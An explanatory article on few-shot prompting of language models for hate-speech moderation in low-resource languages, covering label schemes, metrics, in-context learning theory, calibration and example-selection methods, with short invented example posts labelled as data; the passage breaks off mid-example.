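# Few-shot prompting for content moderation in low-resource languages, and how the choice of examples changes results

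## The task, the languages and the measures

Few-shot prompting means including a few solved examples of a task in the prompt given to a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text it is given). In content moderation, the task is to decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules, and the examples are posts that people have already judged. The method needs no further training and only a handful of judged posts, which makes it attractive for languages where few such posts exist. It is less clear how well it works in those languages and how much the results depend on which posts are in the prompt.

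### A post, a rule and a label

Researchers treat moderation as classification. The task is to give a post a label from a fixed list, based on a rule that sets out what the platform forbids. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026) describes binary tasks (hateful or not), multi-class tasks (one label out of several) and multi-label tasks, in which a post can have more than one label, such as racist and sexist.

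A common scheme labels text as hate, abusive or neutral. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) used it for tweets in 15 African languages. Hate attacks people for their ethnicity, religion, gender or a similar characteristic. Abusive language is swearing or insults that don't target such a characteristic. For example, "you are an idiot" is abusive, and "people from your village are idiots" is probably hate.

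Datasets differ in what they count as a violation. Zubair, Asif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, used a single "toxic" label for hate speech and offensive language in Roman Urdu (Urdu written in Latin letters). Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, kept only the hate labels in their 14 languages and counted everything else, including insults, as non-hate. The same insult therefore counts as a violation in one experiment but not in the other, so their scores can't be compared directly, even for the same model and language.

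### The prompt

In zero-shot prompting the model gets the rule and the new post, and no solved cases. A complete zero-shot prompt, with an invented post, looks like this:

```
Decide whether the post breaks the rule.

The rule prohibits posts that attack or demean people because of their ethnicity, religion, gender, disability or place of origin. Rude language alone does not break it.

Answer with one word: HATE or OK.

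Post: Coast people should never be allowed to run a shop here.
Label:
```

The model continues the text after "Label:", and the continuation is its answer. Few-shot prompting inserts posts with their correct labels ahead of the new one. These are the prompt examples; researchers also call them demonstrations, exemplars or shots. With two examples per class, four in total, the prompt becomes:

```
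Decide whether the post breaks the rule.

Rule: Posts must not attack or demean people because of their
ethnicity, religion, gender, disability or place of origin.
Rude language alone does not break the rule.

Answer with one word: HATE or OK.

Post: The new bus timetable is useless.
Label: OK

Post: Hill people all lie. Don't rent to them.
Label: HATE

Post: Only an idiot would support this team.
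Label: OK

Post: Women have no business driving taxis.
Label: HATE

Post: Coast people should never be allowed to run a shop here.
Label:
```

The model's weights, the numbers set during training, are the same in both cases, so any difference in the answer comes from the added text.

Prompt layout varies between studies. Zubair and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 five toxic and five non-toxic comments, formatted as a chat in which a user sends each comment and the model replies with the correct label. Muhammad and colleagues averaged their results over five wordings of the prompt. Both teams wrote the instructions in English and left the posts in their original language. The term "five-shot" can mean five examples in total or five per class, which makes fifteen when there are three classes.

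Among the four examples above, the remark about the football team is rude but attacks no protected group, so it illustrates the last line of the rule. It is the only example near the boundary, and replacing it with a post about the weather would leave the prompt with four examples but no borderline case.

### Two meanings of "low-resource"

A language can lack text, or a task can lack labels. In the first case there is so little writing in the language for a model to learn from that the model may misread an ordinary sentence. In the second there are few labelled posts for the job at hand, however much the language's speakers write. Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, sorted the research papers that a search for the term turned up. About 65% dealt with low-resource languages and 27% with tasks or domains short of labelled data. Another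 12% simulated scarcity, for instance by using only part of a larger dataset. (Some papers did more than one of these.)

Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, found that researchers have called 1,073 languages "low-resource", with speaker numbers ranging from a few hundred to more than a billion. They built an index that scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the text collections, models, test sets, translations, grammars and dictionaries available for them. Nearly three-quarters of the languages score below 10. Arabic is in the top 20, so it is not low-resource if the term means having few of these resources.

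The hate speech datasets that Bokaei and colleagues started from contained 360,494 posts in English, 15,014 in Arabic and 8,192 in Hindi. These figures cover only the datasets they chose, but other counts also suggest that data is scarcer outside English. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, lists two for Hindi and six more that mix Hindi with English. The gap has narrowed, though. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) reports that English's share of the datasets across eight large languages fell from 100% in 2016 to 39% in 2023, with Arabic among the languages catching up.

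Raw counts also overstate the supply of usable examples. In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) used a Hindi set of 4,594 tweets, of which 12.3%, or about 565, were hateful. The set's compilers had found the tweets through trending hashtags on Covid and Indian politics, so it might well contain no examples of hate against disabled people.

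The mismatch can also go the other way. AfroXLMR, a model built for African languages, had no Tigrinya in its training text, yet Muhammad and colleagues have 5,072 labelled Tigrinya tweets, more than that Hindi set contains. The distinction matters for prompting because examples can plausibly help only with a shortage of labelled data. Four posts can show a model where a rule's limits are, but they will not teach it a language it cannot read.

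### How people actually write

Even a language with plenty of text in books and newspapers can look unfamiliar on social media. One reason is code-mixing, the use of two or more languages in the same post. "Yeh movie bahut boring thi" ("this film was very boring") is a Hindi sentence with two English words. People mostly type such mixtures in Latin letters, but language models asked to produce them often use Devanagari, the standard script of Hindi, as annotators noted in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026).

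Latin-letter Hindi has no spelling standard that people follow, so the word for "not" appears as "nahi", "nahin" and "nhi". *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) attributes the variation to writers' habits, how the word sounds to them and how fast they are typing. A reader recognises all three as the same word, but a language model splits them into different fragments. This could also cause similarity selection, which picks the labelled posts most like each new post, to miss a match when two people make the same remark in different spellings.

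Some languages also have more than one script in daily use. An Urdu speaker can write "this is good" as یہ اچھا ہے or as "yeh acha hai". In the tests of *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), model judgements varied less on Roman Urdu than on Urdu in Nastaliq, its traditional script, but this is weak evidence because only one dataset was in Roman Urdu. Arabic can be written in Arabizi, which uses Latin letters and digits, so "marhaba" (hello) becomes "mar7aba", with 7 for the Arabic letter ح. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for routing rather than moderation, includes 51 items in Arabizi. A multilingual model got 73% of them right and an English-based one 88%, even though the multilingual model was 16 points ahead on text in native scripts. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that does well in one script will do well in another.

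### Precision, recall and macro-F1

Accuracy, the share of posts that get the right label, is a poor measure when violations are rare. Four others do better.

- **Precision** is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful.
- **Recall** is the share of hateful posts that the model flags.
- **F1** combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either one is low.
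- **Macro-F1** is the plain average of the F1 scores of all the classes, so a rare class weighs as much as a common one.

In the Roman Urdu data of Zubair and colleagues, 13,097 of 72,771 comments are toxic, or about 18%. If 18 of 100 posts are hateful, a model that never flags anything classifies 82 correctly. Its recall on the hateful posts is 0, and its F1 is 0 by convention. On the other posts, its precision is 0.82 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is about 0.90. Its macro F1, the average of the two F1 scores, is about 0.45.

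Now suppose a second model flags 20 posts, 12 of them correctly.

| | Never flags | Flags 20 posts, 12 correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 82% | 86% |
| F1 on hate | 0 | 0.63 |
| F1 on the rest | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

Accuracy barely separates a useless model from a fairly useful one. Macro-F1 separates them better, but a model that never flags a post still scores above zero, and its score depends on the share of posts that are hateful. If that share is *h*, the model scores (1 − *h*) ÷ (2 − *h*), which is 0.45 when 18% of posts are hateful and 0.23 when 70% are. A macro-F1 of 0.50 is therefore only slightly better than flagging nothing on the first test set, but much better on the second.

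Hateful posts are far rarer on real platforms than in any of these test sets. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label a representative sample of tweets from one full day. They estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, so a model that flagged nothing would be 99.7% accurate.

Precision also falls when hateful posts are rare. If 18 in 100 posts are hateful, a model that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts will be right in about four out of five flags. At the Twitter rate, 10,000 posts contain 29 hateful ones. The same model would catch 26 of them but also flag about 500 harmless posts, so only about one flag in twenty would be right. GPT-5.1 had this problem when Tonneau and colleagues ran it zero-shot, with high recall but very low precision. A model can therefore score well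 on a research dataset and still do a lot of over-flagging, which means marking harmless posts as violations.

### The rival method

The usual alternative to prompting is a fine-tuned encoder, a smaller language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, from which a final layer computes a label. Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled posts, adjusting its weights so that its outputs better match the labels. Researchers also fine-tune larger generative models this way, as Bokaei and colleagues did with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

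An encoder needs prior training on text in the language, a supply of labelled posts to learn from, and some more to check it against. Computing power is a minor concern. Röttger and colleagues trained 120 single-language encoders in about four hours on a university's ordinary processors. Labels are the real cost, and their experiments put figures on it. They trained encoders on random samples of 10 to 2,000 posts, ten samples of each size, and measured macro-F1 on posts held back from the same dataset:

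| Labelled posts | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 2,000 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

A system that never flagged a post would score about 0.47 on the Hindi data, where 12.3% of posts are hateful, so training the Hindi encoder on 20 labelled posts gave essentially no improvement over that baseline. Each doubling of the data adds roughly the same amount to the score, whether from 10 posts to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000, so the gain from each extra post shrinks quickly. Training first on 20,000 English posts raised the score with 20 Hindi posts to between 0.52 and 0.55, but the advantage had gone by 2,000 Hindi posts.

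These are encoders from 2022, and their scores may overstate how well they detect hate speech. Röttger and colleagues also ran them on Multilingual HateCheck, a functional test made up of short constructed posts that each probe one ability. One Arabic encoder trained on 2,000 posts scored 0.70 on its own dataset but only 0.26 on the functional test, where a model that never flags a post would score 0.23. Its training tweets came from a search for keywords about hatred between Islamic sects, and it had learnt little that applied elsewhere.

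Twenty labelled posts are almost useless by themselves for training an encoder, but they are plenty for a prompt. This is the practical reason to use few-shot prompting. It raises two questions that experiments often fail to separate, which are how many examples to show and which ones to choose. A researcher can test the first by going from no examples to four to twenty, and the second by keeping the number fixed and changing the posts.

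## Theory: why examples in a prompt change a model's answer

Researchers use the term "in-context learning" for the effect of prompt examples on a model's answers. Despite the name, the model may not learn the rule from the examples. An example contains several kinds of information, and a model could give better answers by using only some of them.

### What an example conveys

A prompt might include the post "Hill people all lie. Don't rent to them." with the label HATE. This example shows that HATE is a possible answer and that the answer is a single word after "Label:". It also shows what sort of text to expect, in this case short informal posts. Finally, it links a particular text to a label, which is evidence about the rule for assigning labels. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) separates these four kinds of information and calls them the label space,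 the format, the distribution of the input text and the input-label mapping.

Only the mapping depends on the posts being labelled correctly. If the other three account for most of the benefit, a native speaker's careful labelling adds little to a prompt, and almost any posts from the right platform would work.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

One influential theory starts from how language models train. Most documents keep to one subject and one style, so a model that predicts the next word well has to work out what kind of document it is reading. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, call this hidden property a concept. On their account, a prompt full of examples is a strange sort of document, and the model infers its concept in the same way:

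P(answer | prompt) = sum over all concepts of P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

(The paper uses an integral instead of this sum.) The model's answer is the average of the answers each concept would produce, weighted by how probable the concept is given the prompt. Examples change the answer by changing these weights.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are only two possible rules, "flag anything rude" and "flag attacks on groups", and the model initially assigns them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. A personal insult gets the label HATE with probability 0.9 under the rudeness rule and 0.1 under the group rule. The probability that "You are an idiot" gets the label HATE is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

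Adding one example, "Only an idiot would support this team", labelled OK, changes the weights. That label had a probability of 0.1 under the rudeness rule and 0.9 under the group rule. Multiplying the old weights by these probabilities gives 0.07 and 0.27, or 0.21 and 0.79 after rescaling them to sum to 1. The probability of HATE for the new insult drops to 0.26, so the answer changes from HATE to OK. A post about the weather, labelled OK, would have changed nothing, because that label is equally probable under both rules. In this theory, an example is more useful the more the probability of its label differs between the competing rules, so the choice of examples matters.

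A second borderline example of the same strength would cut the weight on the rudeness rule to 0.03. Xie and colleagues proved more generally that, as examples accumulate, the wrong concepts lose their weight and the predictions become as accurate as they can be. The proof requires that the model has already learned the right concept, and that each example carries more information about the concept than the model loses through the unnatural jumps between examples.

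A test of the idea used small models trained on artificial text built from five known concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, up to 64, and with their length. The examples did not help when the prompts came from concepts outside the training text.

Nobody can list the concepts in real training data, so the evidence for large models is indirect. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) fitted a belief-updating model to a language model's behaviour as it saw more examples with switched sentiment labels, and the fitted model's predictions correlated with that behaviour at 0.96. *AutoElicit* (2024), however, cites work showing that language models break a condition of Bayesian learning. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner's current prediction must equal the prediction it expects to make after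 one more example. The order of examples also changes real models' answers, as shown later, while the multiplication in the simple version above gives the same result in any order, so the theory is best read as an approximation.

### The random-label experiment

If examples teach the rule, wrong labels should make a model's answers much worse. Min and colleagues tested this by keeping the example texts and replacing their labels with ones drawn at random. They used six language models, from 774 million parameters to the 175 billion of GPT-3, and scored each model's answers in two ways, giving the "12 models" reported in the paper. They used 26 datasets, several of them on hate speech, and each prompt contained 16 randomly selected examples. They tested the two largest models on only six of the datasets.

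Random labels cost between 0 and 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification tasks, measured in macro-F1, and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks. Other kinds of damage cost more:

| What the researchers changed | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Correct labels replaced by random ones | 0 to 5 points lost |
| Example texts replaced by random news sentences | 3 to 16 points lost in most set-ups |
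| Label names replaced by random English words | 5 to 16 points lost with the usual scoring method |
| Texts without labels, or labels without texts | About zero-shot level, or worse |

Scores also rose little beyond eight examples. Min and colleagues concluded that the models could already do the tasks. A model trained on a lot of English text already links hostile sentences with the word "hate", and the examples mainly indicate which of its abilities to use. This fits the Bayesian account reasonably well, because the posts are evidence about the concept even when their labels are random.

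Averages over 26 datasets hide exceptions, however, and the paper's appendix names a few hate speech datasets among them.

### Where correct labels matter

The main reply, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), analyzed each dataset separately. It varied the share of correct labels in the prompt and fitted a straight line to the resulting accuracy. The slope, which the paper calls sensitivity, is the number of accuracy points lost for each percentage point of wrong labels. Average sensitivity across 17 classification datasets was as high as 0.309. Sensitivity reached 0.815 for posts from a white supremacist forum, and with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy with all-correct and all-wrong labels differed by as much as 80 points.

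Part of this apparent effect on moderation is an artefact of imbalanced labels. When most posts in the pool are harmless, most correct labels are "not hate", and reversing them all makes most labels "hate". A model that merely repeats the most common label in the prompt then goes from mostly right to mostly wrong without using the mapping between posts and labels. The researchers checked this by balancing the examples on imbalanced hate speech datasets. Average sensitivity was then 0.189 for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J. Correct labels therefore matter for hate speech, but much less than the 80-point figure suggests.

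Their data also gives reason to be cautious about the random-label result. The datasets with sensitivity below 0.1 were mostly ones where the model could barely do the task even with correct labels, so its performance had little room to fall when the labels were wrong.

A model's size also affects how it uses examples. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per class with the labels swapped, so that every positive example was labelled "negative" and vice versa. Small models kept giving roughly the same answers as before. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was mostly following the swapped labels. In another test, they replaced the label names with "foo" and "bar". On an English hate speech dataset, two smaller models in OpenAI's Codex family scored at about chance, while the largest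 passed 80% with eight examples per class. The largest model must have learned something from how the examples paired posts with labels, because "foo" and "bar" mean nothing by themselves.

However, instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow written requests, weakens its ability to follow examples with switched labels. When every label in the examples was switched, the accuracy of Google's PaLM, scored against the original labels, fell to as low as 31%, while its instruction-tuned version never went below chance. The tuned version was better than plain PaLM at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", but worse at learning that "positive" now meant negative. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) showed that training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored much of the ability to follow switched ones.

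Results for small models are mixed. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), about 52% of answers on two film-review datasets matched the switched labels, roughly what guessing would produce. (The paper emphasizes that no answer matched both the true label and the switched one, but that would be impossible with two opposite labels.) *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) ran a similar test on several tasks, including one with the labels hate, neutral and non-hate, and reports that all its models could learn the new associations, even those with just over a billion parameters. The two results are hard to reconcile without a common set-up. Both are compatible with the finding in *Belief Dynamics* that switching sentiment labels takes many more examples than getting a model to adopt a persona.

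### Label counts, order and frequent words

Examples can also move an answer for reasons that have nothing to do with the rule. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, identified three such biases in GPT-3:

- **Majority label bias.** The model favours the label that occurs most often in the prompt. With a single example it often just repeats that example's label, and on one topic dataset accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.
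- **Recency bias.** Labels near the end count for more. After three positive film reviews and then one negative, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
- **Common token bias.** The model favours words that were frequent in its training text. Sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common classes, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Majority label bias is a practical problem for moderation because violations are rare. In the Hindi dataset of Röttger and colleagues, 12.3% of posts are hateful, so a prompt with four randomly chosen examples contains no hateful post about 59% of the time (0.877⁴). With eight examples, this happens 35% of the time.

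*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested such one-sided prompts. In the main task, six models without instruction tuning, of up to 8 billion parameters, labelled short descriptions as "dog" or "cat" after seeing eight examples. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", the models got at most 12% of the dog descriptions right, against 51% to 86% with balanced labels. For the largest model, Qwen3-8B, accuracy was still 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog", but 0% with eight "cat" labels. Random labels did little harm in the same models, as in the work of Min and colleagues, presumably because both label names were still in the prompt. A chat format reduced the gap to 18 points in one instruction-tuned model, but did not help in every model family. Including every label at least once is a simple precaution.

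Liu argues that the models pick from the labels shown in the prompt and that this contradicts the Bayesian account. The stronger evidence comes from prompts with five different nonsense words as labels, where the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and under 0.2% on "dog". The collapse with eight "cat" labels is weaker evidence, since a Bayesian learner could reasonably conclude that the answer is always "cat".

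Order has a large effect even when the examples stay the same. Zhao and colleagues saw accuracy on film reviews range from 54.3% to 93.4% when they changed only the order of four examples. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 orders of four examples on models of different sizes. One order gave 88.7% with one version of GPT-2 but 51.6% with the next size down, and the rankings of the 24 orders for two sizes of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05. With most of the bad orders, the model gave nearly every text the same label. The largest GPT-3 was much steadier on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but it still varied by 7.3 points when separating subjective from objective sentences.

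These models are old, and their exact numbers are weak evidence about current ones. But the problem persists. *Order Matters* (2025), which compares the effect of order with that of the choice of examples, still describes universally good orders as difficult to find. An experiment that compares two sets of examples, each in only one order, may therefore be measuring the effect of order rather than the choice of examples.

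### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues noticed that the biases mostly shift all the scores in one direction. Their method, contextual calibration, measures this shift and removes it. To measure it, they keep the prompt the same but replace the new post with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would score the two labels equally, but with one film-review prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive.

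The correction multiplies each label's score by a weight, chosen so that both labels score equally on an empty input. If the labels' scores on the empty input are *e*₁ and *e*₂, the weights must satisfy *w*₁*e*₁ = *w*₂*e*₂. The simplest choice is *w*₁ = 1/*e*₁ and *w*₂ = 1/*e*₂, which divides each label's score for the real post by its score for the empty input.

Suppose a post scores 0.55 for hateful and 0.45 for not hateful, and with the same examples an empty input scores 0.65 and 0.35.

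| | Hateful | Not hateful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score for the post | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Score for the empty input | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Post ÷ empty input | 0.846 | 1.286 |
| Rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The model flags the post before the correction but not after it. The post looked hateful only because this prompt raises the hate score of every input, and an empty line scored higher than the post did. With two labels, the correction is equivalent to raising the threshold for flagging from 0.50 to 0.65.

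In the original tests, calibration raised accuracy by as much as 30 points. With four examples, the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 rose from 61.0% to 85.9% on sorting news by topic, but only from 93.6% to 94.3% on film reviews, where there was little bias to remove. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues found that calibration raised accuracy, but that results still varied widely with the order of the examples. In Liu's one-label prompts, a gap of 40 points remained after calibration. The method also requires the label probabilities, so it will not work with a service that returns only the chosen word.

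Newer results are less favourable to contextual calibration. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 on eight datasets, with three examples chosen for each text by word overlap. Because the bias changes with the examples, contextual calibration needs three extra runs for every text in this setup. It lowered average accuracy by 1.29 points in the 3-billion-parameter model and raised it by 0.78 in the 7-billion one. On spam comments, the task closest to moderation, it lowered accuracy by 7.65 points in the smaller model and 3.32 in the larger.

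Their own method treats the prompt as a series of Bayesian updates. Before the model reads each example's label, it assigns that label a probability *p*, and the label's surprise is −log *p*. A label with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.2 has a surprise of 1.61. Surprising labels shift later answers more, so a small network learns to predict the total shift from the series of surprises and subtracts it. Average accuracy rose by 4.59 points in the smaller model and 3.54 in the larger. But training the network requires labelled posts, which low-resource languages lack.

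Tan and colleagues also found a reversed recency bias in Qwen2.5, which was less likely to choose the labels of the most recent examples. Advice such as "put a harmless example last" therefore doesn't transfer from one model to another.

Many of the test sets in this research have classes of similar size, but moderation data does not. Batch calibration, another method in the comparison, estimates a model's bias from its average scores over all the texts it has to classify. If nearly all of those texts are harmless, a low average for "hateful" is correct, and dividing by it would cause the model to flag too many texts. Estimating the bias from an empty input avoids this error.

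### Predictions for low-resource languages

All these experiments used English or artificial text. What follows is prediction from the theory, which the later evidence can support or contradict.

The first case is a model that reads the language badly. In the worked case above, the borderline example was informative because the two rules gave its label probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. For a model that can't tell whether the sentence is an insult, those probabilities might be 0.45 and 0.55, and the same example would move the weight on the rudeness rule only from 0.70 to 0.66. The model would still learn the label names and the answer format from the examples, so a small model with a very low zero-shot score could improve sharply with the first few examples and then stop improving. Careful selection should matter less than it does in English, and the biases should matter more, because the model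 gets little evidence from the post to outweigh them. A label name in the local language might make this worse if the word was rare in the training text.

An easy check is to shuffle the examples' labels and rerun the test. If the score hardly changes, the model is probably not learning the rule from the examples.

A model can also fail when it reads the language well but has learned other norms. For instance, a nickname for a clan may be a grave insult locally but look harmless to an outsider. Suppose the model gives the local rule a starting weight of 0.01. If each example is nine times as likely under the local rule as under the usual one, three examples raise that weight to 0.88. If the model reads the language poorly, so that the ratio is only 0.55 to 0.45, it takes 23 examples just to reach one half. If the starting weight is zero, no number of examples can raise it, as happened with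 the unseen concepts in the simulations of Xie and colleagues.

The switched-label experiments are only a partial guide to how models learn local norms from examples. A model that learns to write "negative" for "positive", or "foo" for "hate", is renaming a distinction it already has. A local norm may require a new distinction, which could be harder to convey with a few posts. On the other hand, the norm usually contradicts the model on only some posts, so fewer of the model's judgments have to change. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that prompting alone did badly on switched labels and that fine-tuning did significantly better. If the same holds for local norms, the communities whose rules differ most from the model's would gain least from prompt examples and would need the larger number of labels that fine-tuning requires.

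## General experiments on choosing examples

On the Bayesian account, a good example is a post whose label is likely under one rule and unlikely under the alternatives. Checking this directly would require running the model for every candidate, so most selection methods use a measure that takes less compute, usually how closely a labelled post resembles the new one. Researchers built and tested these methods mostly on English text and on tasks other than moderation, such as answering factual questions and sorting customers' queries.

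### Random selection

Random selection draws examples from the pool by chance and is the baseline for every other method. If the same examples are used for all new posts, the first part of the prompt never changes, so a provider can process it once and reuse the stored result, which is called caching. A method that picks new examples for each post loses most of this benefit.

Few-shot results depend on which examples are drawn. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) ran GPT-3 on sentences from English film reviews with five random sets of examples. Four sets gave accuracies between 93.9% and 95.8%, and the fifth gave 86.9%. A new method compared only with the fifth set could appear to gain eight points because the baseline had a bad draw. A fair comparison needs several random draws and a measure of their spread.

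### Similarity selection

Liu and colleagues replaced the random draw with a search for the labelled texts closest to the new one:

1. An encoder turns every text in the pool into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it.
2. The same encoder turns the new text into an embedding.
3. A formula scores the similarity of the new text to each pool text. A common choice is the cosine, *u*·*v* ÷ (|*u*||*v*|), which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated.
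4. The *k* texts with the highest scores go into the prompt with their labels.

On 100 factual questions, GPT-3 answered 46% correctly when given the ten examples nearest to each question and 31% when given the ten farthest. In the experiment closest to moderation, GPT-3 sorted film reviews into positive and negative, using three examples from a pool of 67,000 labelled sentences. As a control, the researchers classified each review without GPT-3, by a majority vote among the labels of its nearest examples.

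| How the three examples were found | GPT-3's accuracy | Vote alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random selection | 87.95 (± 2.74) | – |
| General encoder | 91.99 | 50.20 |
| Encoder trained further on sentence meaning | 90.40 | – |
| Encoder trained further on sentiment | 93.43 | 92.46 |

With the general encoder, the neighbours' labels were no better than chance, yet GPT-3 still scored four points above the random average. That gain can't have come from the neighbours agreeing on the right answer, so perhaps it came from the texts being similar. It is also only about one and a half standard deviations, so a lucky random draw could match it. GPT-3 did better with the sentiment encoder, but a vote of the neighbours' labels alone was within a point of its score. Most of that accuracy came from the encoder, which had been trained on all 67,000 labelled sentences, and no low-resource language has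 that many labelled posts available for training one.

Gains on question answering were larger. On one set of questions, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 41.6% with 64 examples, partly because a neighbouring question can contain the fact needed for the answer. When GPT-3 had to name the city whose patron god was Zeus, one of the retrieved examples mentioned the statue of Zeus at Olympia. But on another set, with ten examples, those chosen with the general encoder scored 57.5%, slightly below random selection at 59.2%.

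As the pool of candidate examples grew from 1,000 questions to 70,000, results improved with similarity selection and stayed about the same with random selection. A larger pool is more likely to contain a close match, so a language with only a few hundred labelled posts is at a disadvantage.

Examples that closely match the input can also make results worse. *Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model did worst on two question-answering datasets when given the most similar examples. On one of them, it scored 33.9% with these examples and 35.6% with random ones. The paper suggests that the model copied the answer from an example that looked almost the same. The differences are small, but the same problem could arise in moderation. "Only an idiot would support this team" and "Only an idiot would support this tribe" differ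 by one word and probably need different labels.

### Word overlap: BM25

BM25 is an older search formula that needs no encoder. It scores a pool text *d* by the words that it shares with the new text:

score(*d*) = sum over shared words *w* of rarity(*w*) × *f*(*k* + 1) ÷ (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *b* × length of *d* ÷ average length))

Here *f* is the number of times *w* occurs in *d*, and *k* and *b* are constants that limit the effect of repetition and of long texts. In short posts most words occur once, so the score is roughly the sum of the rarities of the shared words. With the usual rarity formula, a word found in 5 of 1,000 posts scores 5.2 and a word found in 500 scores 0.7. A shared nickname for an ethnic group would therefore count about seven times as much as a shared everyday word.

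BM25's extra weight on rare words suits moderation, where a single rare term can decide a case. But BM25 matches only exact words, so it counts variant spellings of a Hindi word in Latin letters as different words. It has a similar problem with languages that build long words from many endings.

No search method works best in every case. In *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning* (Rubin, Herzig and Berant, 2021), a language model translated requests to a digital assistant into formal commands. It got 7.3% exactly right with random examples, 48.7% with examples chosen by embedding similarity and 52.9% with examples chosen by BM25. In *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (Kweon, Kang and colleagues, 2025), embedding similarity beat BM25 on all six English datasets with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

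### Trained retrievers

Resemblance is only a guess at what will help. Rubin and colleagues measured helpfulness with a language model and trained a search system to predict it. For each training example, with input *x* and correct output *y*, the procedure is:

1. BM25 finds 50 candidates with similar outputs.
2. The language model reads each candidate *e* followed by *x*, and the candidate's score is the probability that the model then gives to the correct output, P(*y* | *e*, *x*).
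3. The five highest-scoring candidates become positive cases and the five lowest become negative ones.
4. Two small encoders, one for inputs and one for examples, learn to place *x* near a positive case and far from the negative ones.

Training minimises −log[exp(*s*⁺) ÷ (exp(*s*⁺) + sum of exp(*s*⁻))], where *s*⁺ is the similarity of *x* to a positive example and each *s*⁻ is its similarity to a negative example. Once trained, the system finds examples as quickly as ordinary similarity selection does.

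On commands to the assistant, the method raised accuracy from 52.9% with BM25 to 64.2%. The model that scores the candidates can be smaller than the one that uses them. Examples chosen with the help of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo also improved the results of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, from 52.5% with BM25 to 62.6%.

This method needs a lot of training data. One of the three training sets had 44,000 examples, and scoring 50 candidates for each takes 2.2 million runs of the model. A pool of 500 posts would need only 25,000 runs, but it would give the encoders very little to learn from. The first step, a search for examples with similar outputs, would also need to change, because in moderation the output is a single label and the search would return every post with the same label.

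### Diversity: a case with six posts

The methods described so far score each example separately, so two nearly identical posts can both get into the prompt. Suppose the new post is "Hill people are thieves, keep them out of our market", and the prompt has room for two examples. The posts and similarities below are invented.

| Pool post | Label | Similarity to new post | Similarity to A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
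| A. Hill people are thieves, keep them out of the shop. | HATE | 0.90 | – |
| B. Hill people are thieves! Keep them out of shops. | HATE | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| C. Thieves broke into the hill market last night. | OK | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| D. Keep coast people away from our school. | HATE | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| E. The market opens late on Fridays. | OK | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| F. My phone battery is dead again. | OK | 0.10 | 0.08 |

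Similarity alone picks A and B. The prompt then has one example in two versions, both labelled HATE.

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning* (2022) applied to prompt examples, subtracts a penalty for repetition. It picks the posts one at a time, and the score of each remaining post is

λ × (similarity to the new post) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity to a post already picked)

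where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Post A still comes first. With λ = 0.5, the scores for second place are:

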